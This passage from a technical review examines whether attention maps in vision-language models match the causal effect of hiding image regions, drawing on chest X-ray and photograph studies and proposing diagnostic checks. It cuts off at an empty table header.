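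Small effects on the margin are plausible, because LLaVA-RAD's output depends on the image in a way that text-only agreement doesn't measure. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, removing the image changed the model's answer probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.26, and the divergence was below 0.01 in only 0.5% of cases. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 97% to 69%, the divergence is 0.26 and the margin drops by about 2.7, but the answer stays the same.

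The share of mass inside the box shows where the effects are, not how large they are in total, so a low share isn't evidence of a weak signal either. A causal map of pure noise would spread its mass evenly, so the share inside the box would roughly equal the fraction of the image the box covers, which is likely well above the observed 0.005. The low share suggests that whatever affects LLaVA-RAD's margin lies almost entirely outside the boxes.

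Qwen3-VL shows the same difficulty. Sadanandan and Behzadan count it among the models that use the image, but its causal mass inside the box is 0.031, much closer to LLaVA-RAD's than to MedGemma's. Its attention map puts 0.198 of its mass inside the box, more than any other model in the table, so it looks best when judged by where its attention falls.

Swapping the whole X-ray is a more direct test of total image use. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one condition, the new patient had the same status for the finding in question, and in the other, the opposite status. They counted how many of a model's originally correct answers changed:

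| Model | Changed with the same status | Changed with the opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its answer more often when the status changes, and the first two did. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. These models are related to those in *Attention Without Grounding* but not the same, though the results still support the paper's assumption that MedGemma and Qwen3-VL use the image. The Qwen3-VL result also suggests that a model can depend substantially on an X-ray even if little of its causal mass is inside the boxes.

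Text-only agreement is a weaker test of image use because it depends on how a model answers without an image. Without one, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers, and MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 42.4%, partly because MedGemma then answered "yes" to only 8.1% of the questions. Lotfinia and colleagues also gave the models a photograph of a cat, and every answer from both models was "no". A model that strongly tends to answer "yes" would seem less dependent on the image on PadChest than on a balanced set, because 81% of the correct answers for PadChest in *Consistent but Dangerous* were "yes". In that paper, LLaVA-RAD's text-only agreement was 99.3% on PadChest and 79.5% on a balanced sample of 78 MIMIC-CXR questions.

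## Evidence from everyday images

The near-zero correlations that Sadanandan and Behzadan found might be specific to radiology, because chest X-rays look much alike and differ from most of the pictures in a VLM's training data. Researchers have also studied attention on photographs, charts and text in images, but their results are easy to misread because the researchers compared attention with three different things.

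A model might be shown a photograph of a street and asked, "What is the café called?" If hiding the most attended patches changes the answer, attention matches causal effect. If attention is high inside a box that a person drew around the café's sign, it matches a human judgement about where the evidence is. If attention looks different when the model gets the name right than when it gets it wrong, it predicts correctness. Only the comparison with causal effect tests faithfulness. The three comparisons can give different results. When a model attends to the sign but misreads it, its attention matches both the box and the causal effect, yet the answer is wrong.

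### Scoring an image in bands

*AnswerMap* compares attention with a heatmap made from the model's answers alone. The method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns and shows the model each strip by itself, asking whether the thing in the query is present. It reads the probability of "yes" from the scores for the first word of the reply. The score of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is

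$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}.$$

If the row through the café's sign gets a probability of 0.9 and the column gets 0.8, their shared cell scores 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with a probability of 0.1 scores 0.09. The map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. Each strip appears alone, so the map measures whether a region is sufficient, and a second sign elsewhere in the picture cannot hide the importance of the first.

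If there are signs at the top left and bottom right, multiplying rows by columns also gives high scores to the empty cells at the top right and bottom left. The strips must be wide enough for the model to recognise something in them. With 40 rows and 40 columns, the map was much less accurate than with six or eight.

### Hiding the most attended cells

*AnswerMap* includes a deletion test of several heatmaps on Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions that the model had answered correctly, the test covered the eight highest-scoring cells of an 8 × 8 grid with grey, 12.5% of the image, and asked again. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and how they relate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed:

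| Cells hidden | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Highest in occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Highest in T-MM (attention weighted by gradients) | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Highest in attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Highest in attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Highest in attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, hiding the cells with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random cells. With 400 questions, that difference is too large to be chance. *AnswerMap* counts this result as a failure for attention, which is too harsh, although attention's advantage over random cells was only about a quarter of occlusion's. On GQA, attention had no advantage. Hiding the cells with the most attention changed 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for random cells, and that gap could easily be chance. Attention did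 no better when yes/no questions were left out, with 2.2% of answers changed compared with 5.6% for random cells.

Weighting attention by gradients, as T-MM does, made a large difference. T-MM had about 70% of occlusion's advantage on TextVQA and over 90% on GQA. In the chest X-ray study, however, gradient-times-attention agreed with occlusion no better than raw attention did. The methods and tests differ, but these results suggest that gradients add more useful information for some images and models than for others.

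Some of the answer changes in a deletion test come from altering the picture rather than from removing evidence. *AnswerMap* identified questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could answer correctly with the whole image deleted. Hiding the top cells of its own map still changed 22.0% of those answers, compared with 2.4% for random cells. A half-covered word can look like a different word, so a damaged image may mislead the model more than no image. Blurring the cells instead of greying them gave almost the same results on TextVQA, including 19.3% for best-layer attention.

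According to *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* that the faithfulness of attention varies by input, and that often none of the attended regions is individually necessary. Redundancy would produce the second result, for example if the café's name is on both a sign and an awning.

But hiding the sign and the awning together should change the answer. The GQA test hid all eight attended cells at once, so redundancy within them can't explain the result. Either the evidence extended beyond those cells, or attention was high in the wrong places.

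### Attention and the location of an object

*AnswerMap* also checks each heatmap against the model's own pointing. The model gives the coordinates of the object in the query, and the test looks up the heatmap's score at that point, $g$. One measure, the normalized scanpath saliency, is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the map's average:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{M(g) - \mu_M}{\sigma_M}.$$

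The other metric, AUC, is the probability that the cell containing the point has a higher value in the map than a random cell. Chance level is 0 for NSS and 0.5 for AUC.

This test never changes the image, so it does not measure causal effect. It comes close to a comparison with a human-drawn box, because Qwen3-VL-4B pointed inside the correct box for 94.5% of the queries from RefCOCOg, a set of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph. On 800 of these queries, the heatmaps scored as follows:

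| Heatmap | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 1.36 | 0.824 |
| Occlusion | 1.04 | 0.649 |
| T-MM | 0.33 | 0.656 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.15 | 0.464 |
| Attention, best layer | −0.22 | 0.380 |
| Random | −0.05 | 0.486 |

Occlusion's NSS is three times that of T-MM, but its AUC, which depends only on ranks, is slightly lower. This is probably because hiding a few cells has a large effect and hiding the others has almost none. The large effects raise the NSS, but when the point falls on one of the other cells, that cell's rank is mostly noise. Spearman's ρ has the same weakness because it also uses ranks.

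On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, best-layer attention was above chance, with an NSS of 0.33 and an AUC of 0.634. The below-chance result therefore does not hold across two sizes of the same model, so it is not a general property of attention. *AnswerMap* reports the deletion test for attention only on the 4B model, so it is unknown whether attention on the 8B model would also do better on that test.

The name "best layer" is misleading for the 4B model. *AnswerMap* chose layer 15 of 36 by comparing the attention maps with the model's points on 200 RefCOCOg queries, but the last layer has a higher NSS and AUC in the table. Layer 15 does better on another measure, the correlation between the coordinates of a map's average attention position and those of the model's point, which is 0.22 for layer 15 and −0.04 for the last layer. The results therefore don't establish that every layer is below chance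 by AUC, or show which layer would do best in the deletion test.

*AnswerMap* attributes the low scores to attention sinks. Sinks can explain the negative NSS, because a few very high values raise the map's average above the score of a typical cell, but they can't easily explain an AUC of 0.38, which means that 62% of cells outrank the one the model pointed to. If 5% of the cells were sinks and attention otherwise ranked that cell first, the AUC would still be about 0.95.

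A broader pattern could explain it. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) analysed the attention of four VLMs on 1,800 pairs of images and questions. For any set of patches $S$, it computed the enrichment

$$\text{En}(S) = \frac{\text{share of image attention on } S}{\text{share of patches in } S},$$

which is 1 when a set receives exactly its share. All patches along the outer edge of a 16 × 16 grid make up 23% of the image, so an enrichment of 2 there would mean that they receive 47% of the attention. The analysis found that attention is disproportionately concentrated along the image border. Objects that people ask about are more often near the middle, so a preference for the border would push attention on them below that on a random patch.

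The same bias toward the border could help explain the negative correlations on chest X-rays. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the four models, had an average ρ of −0.117 on PadChest. But the border can't dominate equally in every layer, since that model's best layer marked objects in photographs better than chance.

Other results suggest that these patterns often hide attention to the right location. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* studied ten VLMs and found that, once the visual sinks are removed, the most attended image token is often on the object in the question. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows examples from two sets of photographs in which a VLM had to draw a box around an object. In these examples, attention averaged over all heads was concentrated on the right object, as was attention averaged over only 20 selected heads. When those 20 heads were masked, attention on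 the object largely disappeared and the model drew its box in the wrong place.

A few pictures aren't enough to estimate how often attention marks the right object, so these examples are weak evidence against the AUC of 0.380. *AnswerMap*, by contrast, averaged over 800 queries. The task also differs, because a model that must output a box needs the object's position to answer. Masking the heads is still an intervention, so its effect on the box is causal evidence about the heads that attend to the object.

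Eye movements provide another human reference. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked VLMs to predict where people look when searching a scene, and built maps from the attention weights in the language-model layers of Qwen and Gemma. The attention maps matched human gaze less closely than the models' final answers did. In both this comparison and the pointing test on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model could report a location better than its attention weights indicated it.

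### Attention and correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when attention is sharply focused. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens and computed two measures of the resulting map's shape. The first was its entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few patches. The second was the number of separate clusters formed by the patches in the top 30% of attention, minus one, so a map with a single cluster scored 0.

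The number of attention clusters and the entropy of attention had almost no correlation with correctness, coded as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, across 3,090 questions about object presence, counting, spatial relations and general reasoning. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of clusters, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.034 to 0.036, and −0.012 for entropy. In one example, PaliGemma wrongly answered that a dog was not wearing a collar, even though its attention formed a single tight cluster.

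The 0.001 resembles the correlations from the X-ray study, but Mann and colleagues did not rank patches or compare attention with the effect of hiding them. Their two numbers also don't depend on where the attention falls, so a tight cluster on the dog scores the same as a tight cluster on a lamp post. The result is good evidence against judging an answer by how focused the heatmap looks, but it has little bearing on whether the focus is in the right place.

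Attention carried some information about correctness, though the simple shape of an attention map did not predict it. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725, where chance is 0.5. One that used the model's internal vector from a single layer reached 0.956. The companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports a correlation of 0.43 between correctness and how often ten sampled answers agreed.

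Studies that consider which parts of the image receive attention reach a similar conclusion. Liu and colleagues found high attention to the evidence whether the answer was right or wrong. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compared attention to objects in the picture with attention to objects the model had made up. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both received nearly identical attention in the layers where the model attends most to the image. The study repeated the comparison in three more VLMs to check whether the pattern was general.

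None of this shows that attention is unfaithful. If a model mistakes a coiled rope for a snake, a faithful heatmap highlights the rope, just as it would highlight a real snake. A faithful map can therefore look the same for right and wrong answers, and an unfaithful one could still predict correctness, for example if attention became more scattered on hard questions.

In a causal test, Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its shape does not predict correctness. Strictly, hiding patches tests whether the model depends on their content, and testing attention itself would require blocking it.

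The drop is also hard to interpret without knowing the effect of hiding a different 30% of the image. In the deletion test in *AnswerMap*, hiding a random 12.5% of the image changed 8.2% of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers on TextVQA. The models and questions differ, but part of the drop could come from hiding 30% of the image, regardless of which part.

### Results in favour of attention

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports much stronger evidence that hiding attended regions matters. It adds a small module, a visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model has to check something in the image, it writes a short statement of what to look for. The grounder turns this statement into 32 vectors, which attend to the image, collect information from it and are fed back into the model before it continues reasoning.

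On V\*, a benchmark of questions about fine details and relative positions, the model answered 83.8% of the questions correctly when given the full image. Hiding the regions that the grounder attended to most lowered accuracy to 36.5%, a drop of 47.3 points, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points. This difference is convincing evidence that the attended regions contained information the model needed.

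The heatmap comes from the added grounder, not from the language model's many attention heads, so the result does not show that an ordinary VLM's attention is equally faithful. Hiding a region also removes it from the model's other inputs, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the information passed through the grounder.

Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, used ordinary attention weights to study how models answer questions about charts and other data graphics. For each word of the answer, they combined the language model's attention across all heads and layers and projected it onto the image encoder's grid. They report that a deletion test supports the maps' causal faithfulness.

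Combining attention from every head and layer can easily obscure the informative ones. A deletion test can still succeed when the rank correlation (ρ) is low, because the test depends only on the highest-ranked patches.

A test by Wahba and colleagues uses a stricter control. Their heatmaps start from the gradients of attention in selected heads, and in captions they found that the map for a word such as "a" often already highlights the object that the next noun will name. To check this causally, they hid the regions highlighted for one "a" and measured the fall in the log-probability of its noun, $\delta_{\text{own}}$. They then hid the regions highlighted for the other articles in the same caption and averaged the falls for the original noun:

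$$\text{FWP} = \delta_{\text{own}} - \bar\delta_{\text{other}}.$$

For "a woman leads a horse", the test is whether hiding the regions highlighted for the second "a" lowers the probability of "horse" more than hiding those highlighted for the first. A heatmap that favoured the middle of the picture would be the same for both words and score zero. Wahba and colleagues conclude that the maps contain evidence specific to the coming noun. Their method selects heads by estimated effect and uses gradients, so the result is stronger evidence that attention heads contain this information than that averages of raw weights do.

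In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the measurement most similar to the rank correlation in the X-ray study. They paired ten images with five unrelated captions and chose 20 random regions for each pair, which gave 1,000 samples. They changed each region slightly and measured how much closer the image moved to the caption according to separate image and text encoders. They correlated this sensitivity with the region's average attention in LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients.

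The correlation was positive in most layers of all three models, so attention tended to be higher in regions where a small change had more effect. The correlation peaked in layer 17 of LLaVA-7B, layer 6 of LLaVA-13B and layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B.

Occlusion importance here is the effect on the encoders' description of the image, not on an answer from the VLM whose attention was measured. A prominent dog will probably affect any encoder and attract attention when a VLM describes the photograph, but it may be irrelevant to a question about the weather. The 1,000 samples also come from only ten images, so they are much less informative than 1,000 independent samples. Choosing the best layer using the same samples makes its correlation look higher than it would on new images.

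### Differences that could reconcile the results

The kind of question is probably one of the main differences. The answer to a question about a street sign is in one place, and hiding that place usually removes the answer. Many GQA questions are about objects and relations that the rest of the scene helps to identify. Even with the best map, only 22.4% of correct answers changed on GQA, compared with 53.4% on TextVQA, so there was less causal effect for attention to match. V\* and charts resemble TextVQA because a small detail or a single bar often determines the answer. But the kind of question can't explain the whole difference, because occlusion and T-MM still found influential cells on GQA and attention did not.

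The purpose of the attention also matters. Kwak and colleagues recorded attention while the VLMs described whole images, a task in which prominent objects are relevant by definition. *AnswerMap* drew its attention maps without using the answer, so they could not separate evidence for the answer from other things the question might draw attention to. Hutchinson and colleagues made a separate map for each word of the answer.

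The best layer differs greatly between models. It is layer 6 of 40 in LLaVA-13B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged over layers 10 to 20 for MedGemma, a range that includes neither. Layers 6 and 29 best predicted encoder sensitivity, and *AnswerMap* chose its layer by location, so neither choice shows which layer best predicts the effect of occlusion on an answer. A study that tries many layers also has to test its choice on new images, or its results will be biased in favour of attention.

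Region size can turn a weak correlation into a moderate one without any change in the model. The margin shift from a single patch is often tiny, so noise makes up much of its variation. Suppose a single-patch measurement has reliability $r$, and the $n$ patches in a region are equally important. Averaging their measurements leaves the true importance unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by $n$, which raises the reliability to

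$$r_n = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.10$ and regions of 25 patches, the reliability rises to 0.74. If attention is noise-free and its true correlation with importance is 0.40, the expected correlation is 0.13 for single patches and 0.34 for regions. Real regions contain patches of unequal importance, so the gain would usually be smaller.

Hiding a whole region also reveals redundancy among its patches, which averaging the effects of hiding each patch separately cannot do. Attention could therefore be nearly unrelated to the effect of hiding single patches and still identify a region whose removal changes the answer. The X-ray study hid 0.4% of the image at a time, *AnswerMap* hid 12.5%, and Mann and colleagues hid 30%. Large masks make the comparison less precise, though, because a mask covering 30% of the image can hide the evidence by chance.

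Training is the clearest difference in the work of Zhu and colleagues. An ordinary VLM learns to produce the right text, and nothing in that objective requires its attention to be high on the evidence. Their grounder also received a direct reward for the location of its attention:

$$R_{\text{focus}} = \exp\!\left(-D_{\text{KL}}(A_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,A)\right).$$

Here $A$ is the grounder's attention map, and $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the map that a separate, frozen image-text model produces from the same statement of what to look for. The reward is 1 when the two maps are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The reward counts only when the final answer is correct, so that training does not reinforce attention that accompanies a wrong answer.

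The reward encourages agreement with another model's map rather than faithfulness itself, but on questions about small details the two probably occur together. Accuracy on V\* was only 1.2 points lower without the reward, so it was not essential for finding the right details. Masking the most attended regions of a grounder trained without the reward would show how much of the 47.3-point drop depends on the reward and how much comes from giving the model a separate module for looking things up.

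## How to tell the possible causes of a near-zero value apart

A ρ near zero has three possible causes. The attention map may rank the evidence low. The causal map may contain so little signal that no map could match it. Or the two maps may agree on the few patches that matter but order the other 200 or so so differently that ρ stays near zero. More than one cause can apply at once. Separating them takes further runs of the model, though the first checks need far fewer than the 257 runs for an occlusion map.

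### Blank and swapped images

To measure how much the answer depends on the image as a whole, an investigator can run each question twice more, once with a blank image and once with another patient's X-ray, and record the margin for the original answer each time. If the margin barely moves, hiding single patches can't reveal much, and a low ρ is no evidence about attention. If the blank image lowers the margin by 5 but hiding any single patch lowers it by no more than 0.1, the model uses the image, and the evidence is probably spread over many patches or repeated in several of them.

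The swap is necessary because a model may have a habitual answer to blank images. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used both controls on VLMs. Each question showed two to four outputs of competing computer-vision methods and asked which was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. Six VLMs agreed with the published verdict on roughly 45% to 69% of the questions. With white tiles, or with the pictures from another question, they scored between 26.9% and 33.0%, close to the 32.2% expected by chance, so their answers depended on the images.

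Vu and colleagues also replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", and the models kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy. For a model like this, an attention map read from the words that name the criterion could have a low ρ because the answer barely depends on those words.

A result for one model may not hold for others in the same family. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the larger MedGemma-27B often gave the same answer without the image, while MedGemma-4B depended more on the image.

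The same two images also test the heatmap. If attention ranks the patches of a blank image in almost the same order as those of the X-ray, the map mostly reflects position. *AnswerMap* ran this control on its own maps. On RefCOCOg, the AUC at the point where the model located the object was 0.824 for the correct photograph, 0.500 for a blank image and 0.475 for another photograph, as expected if the maps depend on the image.

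### A second causal map

Recomputing the causal map with a different fill, and again on a grid shifted by half a patch, shows how reliable it is. If two causal maps of the same X-ray have a Spearman correlation of 0.04, the noise formula gives a perfect attention map an expected ρ of at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.20$. An observed ρ of 0.10 would then be half the maximum and should not count as a failure.

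If the two fills give different occlusion rankings, the model is partly responding to the fill. If the rankings match across fills but change when the grid shifts, the evidence may be smaller than a patch or lie on a border between patches.

The second fill should have different faults from the first. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in a chest X-ray model that put 34.6% of its attention on one corner patch, which contained an annotation. Covering the corner with the average pixel value creates a flat grey square, which itself draws attention from heads that respond to contrast. The experiment therefore also used inpainting, which continues the surrounding texture into the hole. Grey and black squares could both draw attention from such heads, so two causal maps made with them might agree only because of this shared fault. Grey and inpainting, or grey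 and blur, make a better pair.

### Hiding groups

If single patches have little effect but the blank image has a large one, the next step is to hide several patches together. For two patches or regions $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

$$I_{ab} = m(\text{all}) - m(\text{without } a) - m(\text{without } b) + m(\text{without both}).$$

A negative interaction indicates redundancy. In the earlier example of two patches of strength 3, the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 if either patch is enough, 0 if their evidence is additive, and +3 if both are needed.

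Researchers can use anatomy to choose which groups to hide. MedFocus, a method by Xiong and colleagues, outlines 11 regions of the chest, such as the heart and each lung. It blacks out a box around each region, then around four left-right pairs, such as both lungs, and selects the region or pair whose removal lowers the probability of the original answer the most.

On questions for which radiologists had marked evidence in both lungs, the heatmap from a single attention head covered at least a quarter of each lung in 5.7% of cases, compared with 37.0% for occlusion and 87.8% for MedFocus. The comparison favours MedFocus because it can only choose whole regions, while a fixed threshold reduced the other maps to small boxes. Still, occlusion would miss evidence in this way if the evidence in the two lungs were redundant.

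Large masks do more general damage, so they need to be compared with masks of the same size elsewhere in the image. When Xiong and colleagues blacked out the region that MedFocus had selected, the average probability of the original answer was 0.22. It was 0.57 when they blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere, so the content of the region mattered, not just the size of the mask.

Attention can also look better or worse than chance depending on the control. In the deletion test on GQA in *AnswerMap*, hiding the most attended cells changed 3.0% of correct answers. Hiding cells drawn at random from the whole image changed 4.5%, while hiding random cells that avoided the top regions of every heatmap changed 2.7%. Drawing from the whole image is fairer, since a useless heatmap would sometimes hit the evidence by luck.

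### Evidence that needs both image and question

The causal map is flat if the question's wording alone makes the answer nearly certain. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) illustrates this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" Hiding the area inside a human-drawn box around the racket hardly changed the model's confidence, so a deletion test would give a correct heatmap a very bad score.

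Their alternative, called Synergistic Faithfulness, applies the interaction formula to patches and words. It requires an explanation method that ranks both. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top share $k$ of the patches and of the words, and let $f$ be the model's confidence in its answer. The deletion half of the measure is

$$\text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\,T) - f(I,\,T\setminus T_k) + f(I,\,T).$$

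The insertion half starts from a blank image and masked text, and reveals the same patches and words:

$$\text{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k,\,T_k) - f(I_k,\,\varnothing) - f(\varnothing,\,T_k) + f(\varnothing,\,\varnothing).$$

The final score averages both halves over all values of $k$. Here is the deletion half for three simple cases, assuming that the top patches and words include everything relevant:

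| Where the evidence is | Confidence with everything | Without top patches | Without top words | Without either | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in image and text together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half in each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete in each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure. An explanation that picks only irrelevant patches and words leaves the confidence at 1 throughout and scores 0, which is better than the −1 of a correct explanation. The measure suits questions that require image and text together, but redundancy, the problem that motivated it, can still distort its scores. The sign is still a useful diagnostic, because a clearly negative interaction between the relevant patches and words suggests that the text can substitute for the image, which would flatten the causal map.

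Ky and colleagues checked their shortcut against the Shapley Interaction Index, which averages the interaction over many combinations of the remaining features. They merged the features into a few groups to make the index computable. On 200 examples, the shortcut and the index had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, and the shortcut took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index.

They then compared explanation methods on three VLMs. Attention rollout averaged 0.101, close to the best score of 0.102, while integrated gradients scored 0.089 and a random ranking scored 0.073. Rollout's success here contrasts with its poor results on chest X-rays, but the difference is modest because the random ranking scored about 72% as high as rollout.

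Their evidence against testing images alone is also weaker than it seems. They ranked nine methods, including the random one, by deleting patches and again by deleting words, and the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.06. An estimate from only nine methods is imprecise, and a method can rank patches well but words badly.

### Sinks, heads and reading tokens

Once the causal map has proved reliable, the next step is to check the attention map by recomputing ρ without the sinks, which requires only the scores already collected. The investigator has to identify sinks by their vectors, or by their high attention on blank images, rather than remove the most attended patches. In the nine-patch example, removing the sink A raises ρ from 0 to 0.43. Removing the two most attended patches, A and B, raises it only to 0.14, because B is the one patch that mattered.

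If removing a few sinks changes ρ from 0.05 to 0.10, they were only a small part of the cause. A large rise after removing 50 patches suggests that attention is high across a broad area that contains little evidence, such as the image border. Removing the same number of random patches shows how much ρ changes by chance.

Trying other heads and other reading tokens can turn up a much better map, but the improvement may be due to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads. Suppose none of them is related to occlusion, they vary independently, and ρ has a standard deviation of 0.26 between images, as it did for MedGemma. The best head would still have an average ρ of about 0.09 over 100 images. An investigator should therefore choose the head on one set of images and report its ρ on another.

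For their box comparison, Xiong and colleagues chose one head per model using 144 questions from patients they had kept out of the evaluation. In *AnswerMap*, the 200 examples used to choose the best layer were also among the 800 in the pointing test. That overlap can only have helped attention's score, so it doesn't explain why the score was low.

Kadir and Sonntag recommend reporting the reading token, the kind of question and the images that produced a set of heads, and comparing the set with many random ones. They also offer a more specific test than blocking the whole image. They arranged four pictures in a grid and blocked the chosen heads from attending either to the picture with the answer or to one of the others. The necessity of the heads for that region is

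$$N = P(c \mid \text{other picture blocked}) - P(c \mid \text{answer's picture blocked}),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of the correct answer. Both terms block a picture of the same size, so general damage cancels out. Sets of heads chosen from the question words or the generated answer achieved 25 to 53% of the largest possible effect. Sets chosen from the last prompt token achieved at most 1%. A near-zero ρ from the last token of this model would therefore say little about its other attention.

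If some head or reading token gives a clearly positive ρ on new images, the original map was a poor summary of attention. If none does, and the causal map is reliable, the case that attention misses the evidence is much stronger. Sadanandan and Behzadan did part of this check by testing nine groups of layers, none of which changed their finding that attention covered radiologists' boxes no better than control boxes. For the base MedGemma, the coverage score was 0.037 for the true box and 0.042 to 0.052 for the controls. They measured overlap with boxes rather than ρ, so a few heads could still correlate with the causal map.

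### Comparing ρ with top-k overlap

Top-k overlap uses the same scores as ρ, so it requires no further runs. If the two maps share 10 of their top 25 patches, compared with 2.4 expected by chance, and ρ is still near zero, the maps agree on the patches that matter but ρ doesn't reflect it. If the overlap is also at chance, irrelevant patches can't be the whole explanation for the low ρ. The overlap between an attention map and the occlusion map from a different image provides a stricter baseline than chance.

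An investigator might also compute ρ only over patches whose shifts exceed the usual difference between two fills. This removes much of the noise, but it tests only whether attention ranks the important patches in the right order, not whether attention separates them from the unimportant ones. In the nine-patch example, B might be the only patch left, and ρ can't be computed from one patch.

### Images where the decisive region is known

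All of these checks are easier to interpret if the procedure has already worked on some images. One way to arrange this is to build images with a planted target. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) made synthetic pages whose grid lines up exactly with a model's patches. They put the target in one patch, or in a few when the text would otherwise be too small to read. In the simplest set, the target is a black patch on a white page. In the harder sets, it is a word, first alone, then among copies of another word, then surrounded by filler text. They repeated the test with the target at every position.

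Their main measures were whether the top patch of a heatmap was the target, and the share of patches that outranked it:

$$\text{rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[s_j > \max_{i\in \text{target}} s_i\right].$$

The heatmaps came from cosine similarity, which measures how closely the direction of a query word's vector matches that of each patch's vector. The results aren't evidence about attention because the heatmaps didn't use attention weights, but the same design would work with them.

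In ColPali, a model for finding documents, the black patch generally ranked near the top but was never first at any position, so a test that checked only the top patch would have counted this as a complete failure. How well ColQwen, a related model, located the target depended on the target's position, with a bias towards the bottom left. All three models, including Gemma 3 4B, tended to locate the target better as the pages looked more like real documents. A planted test should therefore use images similar to those in the study, because a map that works on familiar images can fail on strange ones.

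A single planted target can't validate ρ itself, because agreement on one patch barely raises it. For maps of $n$ patches that agree only on the top $k$, the expected correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}.$$

With 256 patches, this is 0.18 for 16 target patches and 0.56 for 64. A test of ρ needs evidence that covers many patches without being redundant. For example, the image could show a 16-digit number with one digit per patch, and the question could ask whether it matches a given number. Hiding any digit would then remove information the model needs. A large coloured square would not work, because the other patches would still show the colour when one was hidden.

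The other way is to select real images. Xiong and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an editor removed the finding from the radiologist's box, and kept its answer after each of two edits outside the box. One outside edit removed that finding and the other removed any abnormality. Only about 1.4% to 20% of the direct yes/no questions met all three conditions, depending on the model and dataset, which left 1,880 questions across six VLMs.

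Each heatmap was turned into boxes, which were compared with the radiologists' boxes. The table gives the averages in per cent. "Tuned" means that the cut-off was chosen for each model on the 144 separate questions. The values for the whole image follow from the average size of the marked regions.

| Highlighted area | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head, fixed cut-off | 14.0 | 35.3 | 22.6 |
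| Attention head, tuned | 25.3 | 30.8 | 70.2 |
| Occlusion, fixed cut-off | 20.4 | 44.9 | 41.4 |
| Occlusion, tuned | 25.8 | 37.6 | 67.1 |
| MedFocus | 37.9 | 45.4 | 77.7 |
| Whole image | 26.3 | 26.3 | 100 |

With a tuned cut-off, attention has almost the same IoU as occlusion, but highlighting the whole image scores slightly higher than either. The tuning mostly made the boxes larger. Attention again has slightly higher precision than the whole image, and occlusion has a larger lead. The filter may favour occlusion, since the filter and occlusion both remove content. It also shows only that the marked region was necessary, not that it contained all the evidence.

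Xiong and colleagues did not compute ρ between attention and occlusion on these questions. That would give a reference value, which the chest X-ray study lacks. If ρ were 0.4 on the filtered questions and near zero on the rest, the likely cause would be that the marked region, or the image, hardly mattered for the other questions. If ρ were near zero on both sets and the causal maps were reliable, the more likely cause would be attention or the choice of heads.

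### Checks and disclosures

| Check | Result | Likely cause of the near-zero ρ |
|---|---|---|
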